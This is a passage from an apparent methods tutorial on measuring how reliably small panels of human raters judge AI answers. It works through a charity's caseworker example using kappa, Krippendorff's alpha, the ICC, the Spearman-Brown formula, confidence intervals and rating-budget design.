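"Almost perfect" overstates the agreement if the raters' job is to find faults. In the reconstruction, at least one scientist rejected about 17 of every 100 human-written criticisms, but both rejected only 2. The scientists agreed more often about which of the 340 AI-written criticisms to reject. Their overall agreement on these was 87.6%, and similar arithmetic suggests that at least one scientist rejected about 20 of every 100 and both rejected about 7. Kappa is much higher for the AI-written criticisms than for the human-written ones (0.47 compared with 0.12), but AC1 is only slightly higher (0.84 compared with 0.81).

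If the charity asks its caseworkers to flag dangerous answers, AC1 could be high even when they rarely flag the same ones. The manager would learn more by taking all the answers that at least one of two caseworkers flagged and counting how many both flagged.

### Larger panels, ties and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa handles only two raters. For bigger panels, many researchers use Krippendorff's alpha, which works from disagreement:

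α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the full pool would differ. The two caseworkers chose the new version in 66 of their 120 ratings, so two random ratings would differ about 50% of the time. The caseworkers disagreed on 30% of questions, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40.

Alpha has the advantage of working for any number of raters, even if some skipped items, and for graded answers as well as plain choices. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) used it for these reasons with three experts per online community.

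When raters can choose "old", "tie" or "new", a tie is closer to either choice than the two choices are to each other. Accounting for this can change the measured agreement. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI agents for dementia care, used two statistics to measure agreement on 400 comparisons. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters that treats all mismatches alike, was 0.52. Alpha with "tie" as the middle category was 0.59.

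The gap can be much wider. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas written by language models, and at least two experts judged each of 3,888 comparisons. The paper reports 56.8% agreement on overall quality and an alpha of around 0.60 for the same votes. If every vote had been a plain choice between two equally popular options, 56.8% agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.14. Readers could form very different views of the panel depending on which figure they saw, so a team should always report how it counted ties.

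Majority counts are even easier to misread. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. At least two gave the same answer to 310 of 336 questions (92%), but alpha was only 0.34. When a question has only two possible answers, at least two of three raters must agree, so the majority count would be 100% even if all three answered at random.

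### Scores, and the intraclass correlation

For scores on a scale, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variation in scores into three parts. Some of it comes from real differences between the answers. Some comes from raters' habits, because one caseworker gives mostly 4s and another mostly 3s. The remainder mixes each rater's taste for particular answers with plain inconsistency. For one rater, the ICC is the share that comes from the answers:

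ICC for one rater = answers / (answers + habits + remainder)

If a team averages the scores of k raters, their habits and the remainder partly cancel out, so both shrink by a factor of k:

ICC for a panel average = answers / (answers + (habits + remainder) / k)

ICC(2,1) estimates the reliability of a single rater's scores, and ICC(2,k) estimates the reliability of the average score from k raters. A paper that reports only ICC(2,k) can make its raters seem to agree more than they do, because a single rater's scores are less reliable than the average.

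| Statistic | Raters | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two or more | A first look at any choice, alongside the figure that chance would give |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Choices between categories; the weighted form suits grades |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Categories where one is far more common than the rest |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps | Choices, choices with ties, grades or scores |
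| ICC for one rater | Two or more | Scores, when one person will rate each answer in future |
| ICC for a panel average | Two or more | Scores, when the team will use the average |

### Nine raters on 100 prompts

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, say theirs is the first study to work out how the reliability of preference ratings grows with the number of raters. They took 100 prompts, each with two answers, from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with 21 language models from 2024 or earlier. Some participants read the answers and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. Forty-eight people in the reading group passed an attention check, and each judged up to 20 prompts, so every answer received about nine ratings. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "terrible" to "perfect"; the software recorded its position as a number from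 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. Then they chose the better answer or called a tie.

For the written answers, the ICC was 0.241 for one rater and 0.738 for the average of about nine. Less than a quarter of the variation in one rater's scores came from differences between the answers. For the spoken answers, the ICCs were 0.312 and 0.806. Broukhim and colleagues call the single-rater figures poor and consider 0.738 just short of good.

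The participants were members of the US public judging general chat, and experts judging a narrow task might agree more closely or less. The ICC also depends heavily on which items are rated. When the researchers recalculated it for two subsets of 30 prompts, the single-rater figure for text fell to 0.147 on one and 0.085 on the other. Even careful raters agree less when two answers are nearly equal in quality.

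Most of the noise in the second subset came from how each person reacted to each answer, which accounted for 470 units of variance. Raters' general harshness or leniency added 171, and differences between the answers themselves contributed 59. A manager comparing two versions can ignore raters' harshness, because a harsh caseworker marks both versions down, but leaving it out would raise the ICC only from 0.085 to 0.11.

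In the same subset, the researchers repeatedly split the text raters into two random halves and checked which answer each half scored higher. Each half had about four or five ratings per answer, and the two halves picked the same winner only 54% of the time on average. The study's reading and listening groups picked the same winner on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Broukhim and colleagues attribute much of that disagreement to the difference between reading and listening, but two groups of readers might not have agreed much more often.

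Agreement was higher where one answer was clearly better. A single reader's scores gave the same winner as the full panel's on 61% of all prompts. With GPT-4o as an extra judge of the gap between the answers, agreement was 78% on the fifth of prompts with the largest gap and 49%, no better than chance, on the fifth with the smallest gap.

Answer order and length also shifted the scores. Participants rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. An answer one standard deviation longer than average scored about 4.9 points more in text and 3.5 points more in speech. The order effect lowers agreement because the software varied the order, which pushed different raters towards different answers. The shared preference for length raises the ICC, whether or not the longer answer is better, because every rater saw the same long answer.

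### An alpha of almost zero

Broukhim and colleagues also calculated three versions of Krippendorff's alpha for the written answers. Alpha was 0.228 for the slider scores, close to the single-rater ICC. For the choices, it was 0.217 when the researchers matched each choice to the answer it referred to and counted ties as halfway, and 0.031 when they used the raw labels "A", "B" and "tie".

That last figure mostly reflects how the answers were labelled, rather than people choosing almost at random. "A" meant whichever answer a participant saw first, and the software had varied the order. Suppose all five caseworkers prefer the new version's answer to a question. Three see it on the left and click "A", and two see it on the right and click "B". The raw clicks show a three-to-two split even though the panel was unanimous. Over many questions with random positions, the raw clicks of a panel that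 always agreed would have an alpha of about zero.

Replacing "A" and "B" with the names of the versions before calculating anything solves this. Varying the order is still worthwhile, because otherwise the order effect would favour the same version every time.

### How much averaging helps

A team that knows the reliability of one rater can predict the reliability of a larger panel with the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used for over a century. Its derivation takes only a few lines. Treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error, and let T be the variance of true quality and E the variance of one rater's errors. The reliability of one rater is then

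r = T / (T + E)

If k raters make independent errors, averaging their scores leaves T unchanged and divides E by k. The reliability of the average is

T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E)

Only the ratio of T to E matters, so one can set their total to 1. Then T is r, E is 1 − r, and the reliability of the average becomes

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies this to the 0.241 that Broukhim and colleagues found, and to a hypothetical panel of experts whose single-rater reliability is 0.5.

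| Raters | One rater at 0.241 | One rater at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The formula can be rearranged to give the number of raters needed for a target reliability. Raising reliability from 0.241 with one rater to 0.8 takes 0.8 × 0.759 / (0.241 × 0.2) = 12.6, so 13 raters. Each extra rater adds less than the one before. Going from one rater to five adds 0.37, while going from nine to thirteen adds only 0.06.

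A clearer question, such as "Which answer would you send to a caller who is two months behind with the rent?", might also improve reliability. The two columns show that three raters with an individual reliability of 0.5 are together slightly more reliable than nine at 0.241. If the clearer question raised the caseworkers' individual reliability to 0.5, it would help more than recruiting several colleagues.

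Some tasks need almost no averaging across raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996 for the average of nine people who rated 300 AI responses. The formula implies an ICC of about 0.965 for a single rater, which fits the average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. It would take the average of nearly 90 PRISM raters to be as reliable as one of these raters. Agreement this close is unusual for open-ended judgements and suggests that the good and bad responses were very easy to tell apart, or that the raters followed criteria that left little room for opinion.

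The formula holds only if the raters' errors are independent. The five caseworkers who missed the new appeal deadline all made the same error, so averaging their scores would not remove it. Their scores would agree, and the formula would count the shared mistake as part of T, the true quality.

These figures also describe the score of a single answer. A win rate averages over 60 questions as well as five raters, so it can be steadier than the result for any one question. *Ideation Arena* shows this on a larger scale, with more than 6,000 votes. Its experts often disagreed about individual ideas, but when the researchers re-ranked the models 200 times, each time leaving out a random half of the experts, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking.

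### How much depends on who is asked

A panel of three produces three pairwise agreement figures, which can differ widely. For *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) recruited six people from their own company, three software engineers and three computer science researchers, and divided them into two panels. Each panel judged 75 pairs of customer-service conversations handled by small AI models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and nemotron-lightning-3.5). For each pair, raters had to choose the better conversation on one stated criterion: friendliness, clarity or whether the agent solved the problem. All six had read the same guidelines.

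| Pair of raters | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1: raters 1 and 2 | 81.3% | 0.63 |
| Panel 1: raters 1 and 3 | 65.3% | 0.32 |
| Panel 1: raters 2 and 3 | 70.7% | 0.41 |
| Panel 2: raters 1 and 2 | 66.7% | 0.34 |
| Panel 2: raters 1 and 3 | 65.3% | 0.27 |
| Panel 2: raters 2 and 3 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

On the same 75 pairs and with the same guidelines, the company could have reported "substantial" agreement if it had asked only raters 1 and 2 of the first panel, but only "fair" agreement if it had asked raters 1 and 3. The second panel agreed less overall, with an alpha of 0.24 compared with 0.45 for the first, but it judged different conversations, which may have been harder to tell apart. Only comparisons within a panel isolate the effect of who the raters were, and with 75 items, some of each difference will be due to chance.

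Dropping rater 3, who agreed least with the others on the first panel, would raise the agreement figure without making the ratings more valid, since rater 3 may have noticed something the other two missed.

Agreement averaged 67.6% over all six pairs, between the early figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but raters still do not routinely agree closely, even with newer models and written guidelines.

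Chang and colleagues also asked the raters how certain they were. Alpha was 0.55 on the 41 conversation pairs where all three raters said they were certain, and 0.27 on the other 109. Even when two raters said they were certain, they chose different conversations between 15% and 32% of the time.

### Agreement with oneself

Raters also disagree with their own earlier ratings. A team can check for this by having each rater rate some items again after a delay. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that this check doesn't measure differences between raters, because both ratings come from the same person.

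In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers in a pair, but only one answer drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first rated an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". A changed rating could mean that they chose "about the same" the second time, not that they switched to the other answer. The researchers concluded that the "slightly better" ratings were too unstable to use when testing their reward model.

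Those participants were judging answers to their own questions, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of the inconsistency. Carelessness may not explain it either. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. They gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks where the responses were identical, so they were apparently paying attention. But when they later saw ordinary pairs again in reverse order, they gave the same overall similarity score in only 16 of 24 cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds similar instability in large public sets of ratings.

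How consistently raters repeat their own choices limits how often two raters can be expected to agree. Suppose each caseworker has a settled preference on every question but clicks against it one time in five. A caseworker who answers the same question twice makes the same choice if both clicks follow the preference (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both go against it (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. By the same calculation, two caseworkers with identical preferences would also agree 68% of the time.

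The 70% agreement between the phone caseworker and the appeals caseworker could therefore reflect inconsistency or a real difference in what they want. If each repeats only about 70% of their own choices a week later, they may want the same things from an answer but choose inconsistently, and more ratings will help. If each repeats 90%, inconsistency is too small to explain the 30% disagreement, and they disagree about what makes a good answer.

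## How much can a result from a few raters show?

The charity's developer rewrites the assistant's instructions again, and the same five caseworkers compare this revision with the current version on 40 new questions. Each caseworker judges all 40 pairs of answers, which gives 200 ratings. The caseworkers prefer the revision in 116 of these, a win rate of 58%. The figure would have been different with another 40 questions or another five caseworkers, and the manager needs to know by how much.

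### Why 200 ratings are not 200 observations

The simplest calculation treats the 200 ratings as independent, each with a 58% chance of favouring the revision. The standard error, the typical size of the error in such a result, is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, here from 51% to 65%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so the revision looks better.

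But all five caseworkers judged the same 40 pairs. If the revision's answer to one question contains an obvious mistake, most of them will reject it, and the fifth rejection adds little to the first. The correlation between two caseworkers' ratings of the same pair measures this overlap. Suppose it is 0.24, about the same as the single-rater ICC that Broukhim and colleagues found for written answers. With k raters per pair, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

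1 + (k − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.24 = 1.96

The 200 ratings are then worth about 102 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 48% and 68%, which includes 50%.

Closer agreement among the raters would make the panel's verdict on each question clearer but the overall win rate less certain. If all five always voted together, the manager would have only 40 independent observations, one per question, and the interval would run from 43% to 73%.

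The caseworkers also differ in how much they like the revision. Suppose they preferred it in 28, 26, 24, 20 and 18 of the 40 pairs, giving win rates from 70% down to 45%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Some of that variation is chance, since each caseworker made only 40 choices. Removing the amount expected from chance leaves a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the five are treated as a sample of caseworkers in general, the result also depends on which caseworkers happened to be on the panel. This adds 8²/5 to the variance, and the interval widens to 46–70%.

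| What the interval allows for | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent ratings | 3.5 | 51% to 65% |
| Raters judging the same pairs | 4.9 | 48% to 68% |
| The same pairs, and differences between raters | 6.1 | 46% to 70% |
| Differences between raters, with unlimited pairs | 3.6 | 51% to 65% |

The last row shows that even if the five caseworkers judged every question a client might ask, the interval would be no narrower than the one the manager started with, because there would still be only five raters. The intervals are also somewhat optimistic, since five win rates give a poor estimate of the spread between raters. The true spread could easily be half or double the 8 points assumed here.

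In the charity's first test, the new version won 60% of 300 comparisons on 60 questions. Assuming the same correlation and spread, the same calculation gives an interval for the win rate from just under 50% to just over 70%. The manager had some reason to switch, but not a strong one.

Which interval to report depends on whether the claim is only about these raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring reliability, explains this for a panel of three language models used as raters. If the panel is the whole instrument, one can treat its members as fixed and report a higher reliability, but the scores then describe only what this panel judges. The same applies to human raters. If these five are the only caseworkers who will ever use the assistant, the right interval is 48% to 68%. If the manager wants to persuade the charity's other offices, the right interval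 is 46% to 70%.

### When raters differ more than the models do

In some tests, differences between raters matter far more than in the charity's example. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined a benchmark they had built. Eight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 27B and Claude 3 Haiku, had each chosen emojis to express the emotion in 290 Bangla sentences. Three fluent speakers scored every choice from 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 ratings.

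The usual test averages the three raters' scores and compares two models sentence by sentence. By this test, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead treated each rater as a single observation, no pair did, because the raters favoured different models. All three put the same model ahead in only 5 of the 28 pairs.

Sadab and Sakhawat then calculated how reliable the ranking of models would be with other numbers of raters and sentences. With three raters, reliability would stay below 0.8, a common target, however many sentences they rated. With the existing 290 sentences, reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters. That estimate is rough because it is based on how only three people differed. Judging emojis is also unusually subjective, and the raters' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.014. Caseworkers who check answers against benefit rules should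 agree more.

The paper recommends a small pilot in which every rater judges every item. The pilot can show whether the team needs more items or more raters while most of the budget is still unspent.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

A simpler check, which needs no model of the errors, is to recalculate the result leaving out one rater at a time. For the five caseworkers, this gives the revision win rates of 55%, 56%, 57.5%, 60% and 61%. All are above 50%, so no single caseworker decided the result.

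*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where one person made a large difference. The study tested whether people like an assistant that volunteers a useful next step after finishing a task. Eight online raters compared two replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro to the same conversation, one ordinary and one written with instructions on what a good proactive reply contains. In 144 comparisons, not counting ties, the raters preferred the instructed reply 79.9% of the time, with a 95% interval from 74.1% to 85.5%.

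One rater preferred the instructed reply in only 4 of 20 comparisons and spent a median of 20 seconds on each. The researchers had planned to repeat the analysis without anyone whose median time was under 60 seconds. Without this rater, the figure rose to 89.5%, which is outside the first interval.

That is possible because the interval came from resampling the conversations and not the raters. It measured only how much the result might change if the same eight people judged other conversations.

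The published figures imply that leaving out any one of the other seven raters would give a result between about 77% and 81%. The conclusion that people prefer the instructed reply therefore holds whichever rater is left out, but the size of the preference depends heavily on one person.

It is less clear whether that person was careless. Someone clicking at random would choose the instructed reply about 10 times in 20, with a less than 1% chance of choosing it 4 times or fewer. The rater may have skimmed both replies and preferred the ordinary one. A speed limit set in advance is still a fair reason to exclude someone, because it doesn't depend on which answers they chose. Harfi and colleagues kept the figure from all eight raters as their main result and reported the other alongside it, which is a good rule for any team.

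In the emoji study, leaving out one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first with one rater left out and last with another left out. A team should not choose a model based on a ranking this unstable.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a team can only leave out people who took part. The charity's result might stay the same whichever one of its five caseworkers is left out, but still change if a sixth joined from another office.

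### The top-rated of ten candidates

So far the panel has compared only two versions. Suppose the developer instead writes ten sets of instructions, and the charity adopts the one the panel scores highest. The winner is probably better than average, but its score probably also benefited from luck and so overstates its quality.

If both quality and error follow a normal distribution, one can calculate the size of this effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and let r be the reliability of their measured scores, meaning the share of the variance in those scores that comes from true quality. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of s/√r. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a constant that *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives. The winner's measured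 lead over the average candidate is therefore

1.54 × s/√r

On average, only a share r of any measured lead is real. The true lead is

r × 1.54 × s/√r = √r × 1.54 × s

The rating thus overstates the winner's lead by a factor of 1/r.

| Reliability of the scores | True lead of the winner | Measured lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.75 s | 3.14 s | 4.2 times |
| 0.50 | 1.09 s | 2.18 s | 2.0 times |
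| 0.61 | 1.20 s | 1.97 s | 1.6 times |
| 0.90 | 1.46 s | 1.62 s | 1.1 times |

Suppose the ten sets of instructions have true win rates against the current version that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the reliability is 0.5. The winner will typically have a measured win rate of about 61% and a true rate of about 55%. The charity should still adopt it, because it is the best guess among the ten, but the manager shouldn't tell anyone to expect 61%.

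If the candidates are worse than the current version on average, the winner may not be an improvement. If their true win rates average 45%, the winner's measured rate would still be about 56%, but its true rate would be about 50%. This is a realistic worry. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports experiments in which small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite often helped, since the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instructions they were meant to replace.

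Hu and Tang also measured how inflated the winners' scores were. In each round, a model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters wrote four new sets of instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current set on a fixed group of test items. The tasks had known right answers, so the study used no human raters and the errors came mainly from the choice of items. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 fresh items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

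Newer models had the same problem. In a test on 16 items, GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, appeared to improve Qwen3.5-4B's sorting of bank customers' queries by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

The remedy is to test the winner on items that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang scored the first and final instructions on 64 unused items, which removed the inflation on average, although single estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. The charity could hold back some of its questions for this retest. New questions won't correct for the tastes of the five caseworkers who chose the winner, so the retest should involve other caseworkers if any are available.

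### More items, or more raters per item?

Few datasets contain enough ratings of each item to show directly how many a test needs, so researchers mostly rely on simulation. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical models to seven sets of human ratings, mostly about toxic, hateful or abusive text. They then simulated two AI models rating the same text, one that rates just as people do and one whose ratings differ from people's by a known amount. A good test should detect that difference.

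The best design depended on how the researchers scored the two models. When they used the average distance between a model's rating and the human average, adding raters per item helped most, because it makes the human average more stable. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item.

The other score counted the items on which one model came closer than the other to the human average. Homan and colleagues conclude that more items help this score most, because a small change in the average seldom changes which model is closer. But when they looked for the smallest budget that would detect a fairly small difference, the best design for this score also used 100 raters per item in six of the seven datasets.

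Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, draw a rule of thumb from related simulations. A team should add items if it only wants to know whether a model matches the majority's view, and add raters if it wants to capture the range of opinion. Korn and Welty say that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few.

These simulations treated the ratings of different items as unrelated, as if a new group of strangers had judged each one. A small panel is the opposite, because the same few people judge everything. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters by resampling real ratings in three ways:

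- **Whole panel:** the program drew items and raters separately and kept each rater's ratings across all the items. This requires data in which everyone rated everything, such as DICES, where 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations.
- **Unlinked:** the program drew new raters for every item, which loses track of who gave which ratings.
- **Batches:** the program drew groups of items that the same people had judged, then drew items and raters within each group. This suits a Stanford set of 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people rated for toxicity in batches of 20.

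The researchers again compared two simulated models. One gave ratings like those of the human raters, and the other was the same except that 20% or 30% of its ratings were randomly changed. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings they tried that was enough to find a significant difference between the models. "Majority" means scoring a model by how often it matches the majority rating, and "distribution" means scoring it by how closely it matches the full spread of ratings.

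| Data and score | 30% changed, unlinked | 30% changed, raters tracked | 20% changed, unlinked | 20% changed, raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, majority | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| DICES, distribution | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, majority | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, distribution | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Tracking who gave each rating left two of these eight budgets unchanged and raised the other six, up to fivefold in the toxicity data. Even where the budget stayed the same, the evidence was weaker. On DICES with 30% of ratings changed, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.045 with raters tracked and 0.019 without. Leaving out who gave each rating therefore makes a result look more certain than it is.

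The best number of raters per item also differed between the two datasets. On DICES, when raters were tracked and 30% of ratings were changed, it was between 40 and 100 for every score that reached significance. On the toxicity data, a single rater per item was often best. To test whether panel size explained such differences, Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters and reran the simulations. The p-values then behaved much like those for the toxicity data, and they suggest that the small number of raters in both may be the reason.

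If so, a team with five raters can't use resampling to find out how many raters it needs. Even thousands of resamples from the charity's five caseworkers would contain only those five people's opinions.

The budgets in these papers are a poor guide for the charity because the differences between models are simulated, and the people in the data were labelling text as safe or toxic instead of choosing the better of two answers. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) ranked AI systems on the documents they produced, and compared rating a set of documents once with rating half as many twice. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings for the same number of ratings.

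### How to split a fixed budget

A team with a fixed number of ratings has to decide how many people will rate, how many items they will cover and how many items they will share. If every pair gets the same number of ratings, the variance of the charity's win rate is approximately

0.58 × 0.42 × (0.24 / pairs + 0.76 / ratings) + 0.08² / raters

The table applies this to different ways of collecting 200 ratings, with a small adjustment for the mixed design in the second row. Each margin is half the width of the 95% interval, in percentage points.

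| Design | Different pairs | Margin for this panel | Margin for caseworkers in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, all pairs shared | 40 | ±9.6 | ±11.9 |
| 5 raters, each with 20 shared pairs and 20 of their own | 120 | ±8.3 | ±10.9 |
| 5 raters, no pairs shared | 200 | ±6.8 | ±9.8 |
| 10 raters, all pairs shared | 20 | ±12.2 | ±13.1 |
| 10 raters, no pairs shared | 200 | ±6.8 | ±8.4 |
| 20 raters, no pairs shared | 200 | ±6.8 | ±7.7 |

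To choose a version for this panel's own use, the charity should spread the ratings over as many questions as possible. With 200 different pairs, the simple interval from 51% to 65% is correct.

**To show that other caseworkers would agree**, a study needs more raters, but each can judge fewer pairs. For the interval around 58% to lie wholly above 50%, five caseworkers who all judged every pair would need about 250 pairs, or 1,240 ratings. Ten caseworkers who judged different pairs would need only about 240 ratings between them, or 24 each. If everyone judges the same pairs, adding raters without increasing the total number of ratings can widen the margin. For example, ten people judging the same 20 pairs give a wider margin than five judging the same 40.

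Raters have to share some items so that their agreement can be measured. Without shared pairs, the manager can't tell whether a caseworker with a low win rate dislikes the revision or happened to get questions that the revision answers badly. The design with 20 shared pairs is a reasonable compromise, although it gives only a rough estimate of agreement. Having more than two people rate the shared pairs also helps, because two people can't show whether people in general agree or only those two, as *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) says of its own two raters.

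A team choosing among many sets of instructions should split its ratings between two rounds. A short first round can narrow ten candidates to one or two, and the second should compare these with the current version on new questions. It makes sense to save at least half the ratings for the second round, since only that round gives a fair estimate of the improvement.

**When collecting training data** on a fixed budget, it is usually better to get one rating per pair than several. Suppose a random 20% of ratings are wrong. If three caseworkers judge each pair and the majority decides, only about 10% of the labels will be wrong, but 200 ratings will cover about 67 pairs instead of 200.

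**To get the right verdict on particular items**, such as which of 40 answers are too dangerous to send, the charity should have several caseworkers judge every answer. The verdict on each answer matters more here than the average across answers, and rating more answers would not correct a mistaken verdict on one of the 40.

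## Why do raters disagree, and what should be done about it?

Asking several caseworkers to judge the same answer resolves disagreements only if they arise by chance. Suppose three of the five would send a draft and two call it dangerous. If the two rated it in a hurry, the manager can ignore their ratings. If they know something the others don't, ignoring their ratings could let a harmful answer through. And if they hold advice to a different standard, the charity has to decide which standard to use.

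*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, groups its sources into the material, the task and the raters, and separates random variation from variation that follows a pattern. A small panel can look for four causes, each with its own test:

| Cause | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Wrong verdicts even on easy items | Plant a few items with an obvious answer, such as a draft that only repeats the client's question |
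| Preferences made up on the spot | Sound verdicts on easy items, but changeable ones on close or unfamiliar items | Repeat some items after a delay and reword others |
| Unclear criteria | Each rater is consistent, but they read the question differently | Define the question more narrowly and see whether agreement rises |
| Settled differences of professional judgement | Each rater is consistent, and they still disagree once the question is clear | Ask each rater to predict the others' verdicts |

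Unclear criteria and settled differences are the easiest to confuse. To tell them apart in the case of the tenant in arrears, the manager could tell all five caseworkers that the answer is for a caller on the phone line. If the appeals staff then switch to the short answer, the original question was unclear. They may instead stick with the long one because they think leaving out an exception is wrong, whoever is asking. If they can also predict that the phone staff will choose the short one, they understand the other standard and reject it.

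### Do raters give the same answer twice?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM is the collection of chatbot conversations that Broukhim and colleagues drew on. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no preference and gave a number because the task required one. They attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. For instance, one person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps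 because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like slips, and one looked like a genuine view that hadn't yet settled.

These labels rest on the researchers' reading of each exchange. Someone clicking at random could also give a greeting 10, 50 and 100, so the scores alone can't distinguish carelessness from having no preference. It is also unclear how common the problem is. In the main analysis, 19.9% of near-identical pairs in PRISM received scores at least 15 points apart, but the figure was 54.9% in a check on a larger pool of pairs.

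PluriHarms can be used to test whether wording affects ratings, because it contains three pairs of requests that, in one researcher's judgement, ask for the same thing in different words. A person's scores for the two versions were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Most people were fairly consistent, but a panel of five could easily include someone who wasn't.

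Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The filter compared how much a person's scores varied within each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests, and didn't use repeated or reworded items. The requests in a theme can range from mild to severe, so a careful person who tells them apart may look inconsistent.

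The 18.6% may also overstate the effect, because it appears to add two results together. The researchers simulated panels of five and compared their verdicts with those of panels drawn from all the raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the published percentage combines these, removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

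Those raters also scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing them makes the panel stricter as well as more consistent, so a team should check whether it wants a stricter panel.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which also occur among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They add that large datasets will not average the errors out if the errors lean one way, as these seem to, and a panel of five has little to average anyway. Better statistical models cannot solve the problem either, because no model can recover a preference that a person never had. The checks need not cost much, they argue, since a small set of repeated items is enough to be useful. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

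They advise repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 60 questions, the charity can't do both, since 8% is only about five questions. Even fifteen repeats would give only a rough result for each caseworker. A caseworker who repeats 70% of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 47% to 93% on 15 items. Pooling all five caseworkers' repeats narrows the margin to about 10 points either way, which gives a fair idea of how consistent the panel is but doesn't show which caseworkers are inconsistent.

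### Does the format create the disagreement?

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the same items cause disagreement when the rating format changes. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's 2022 data, with two students judging each pair. Each student scored every reply on its own from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better reply in each pair and rated how much better it was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

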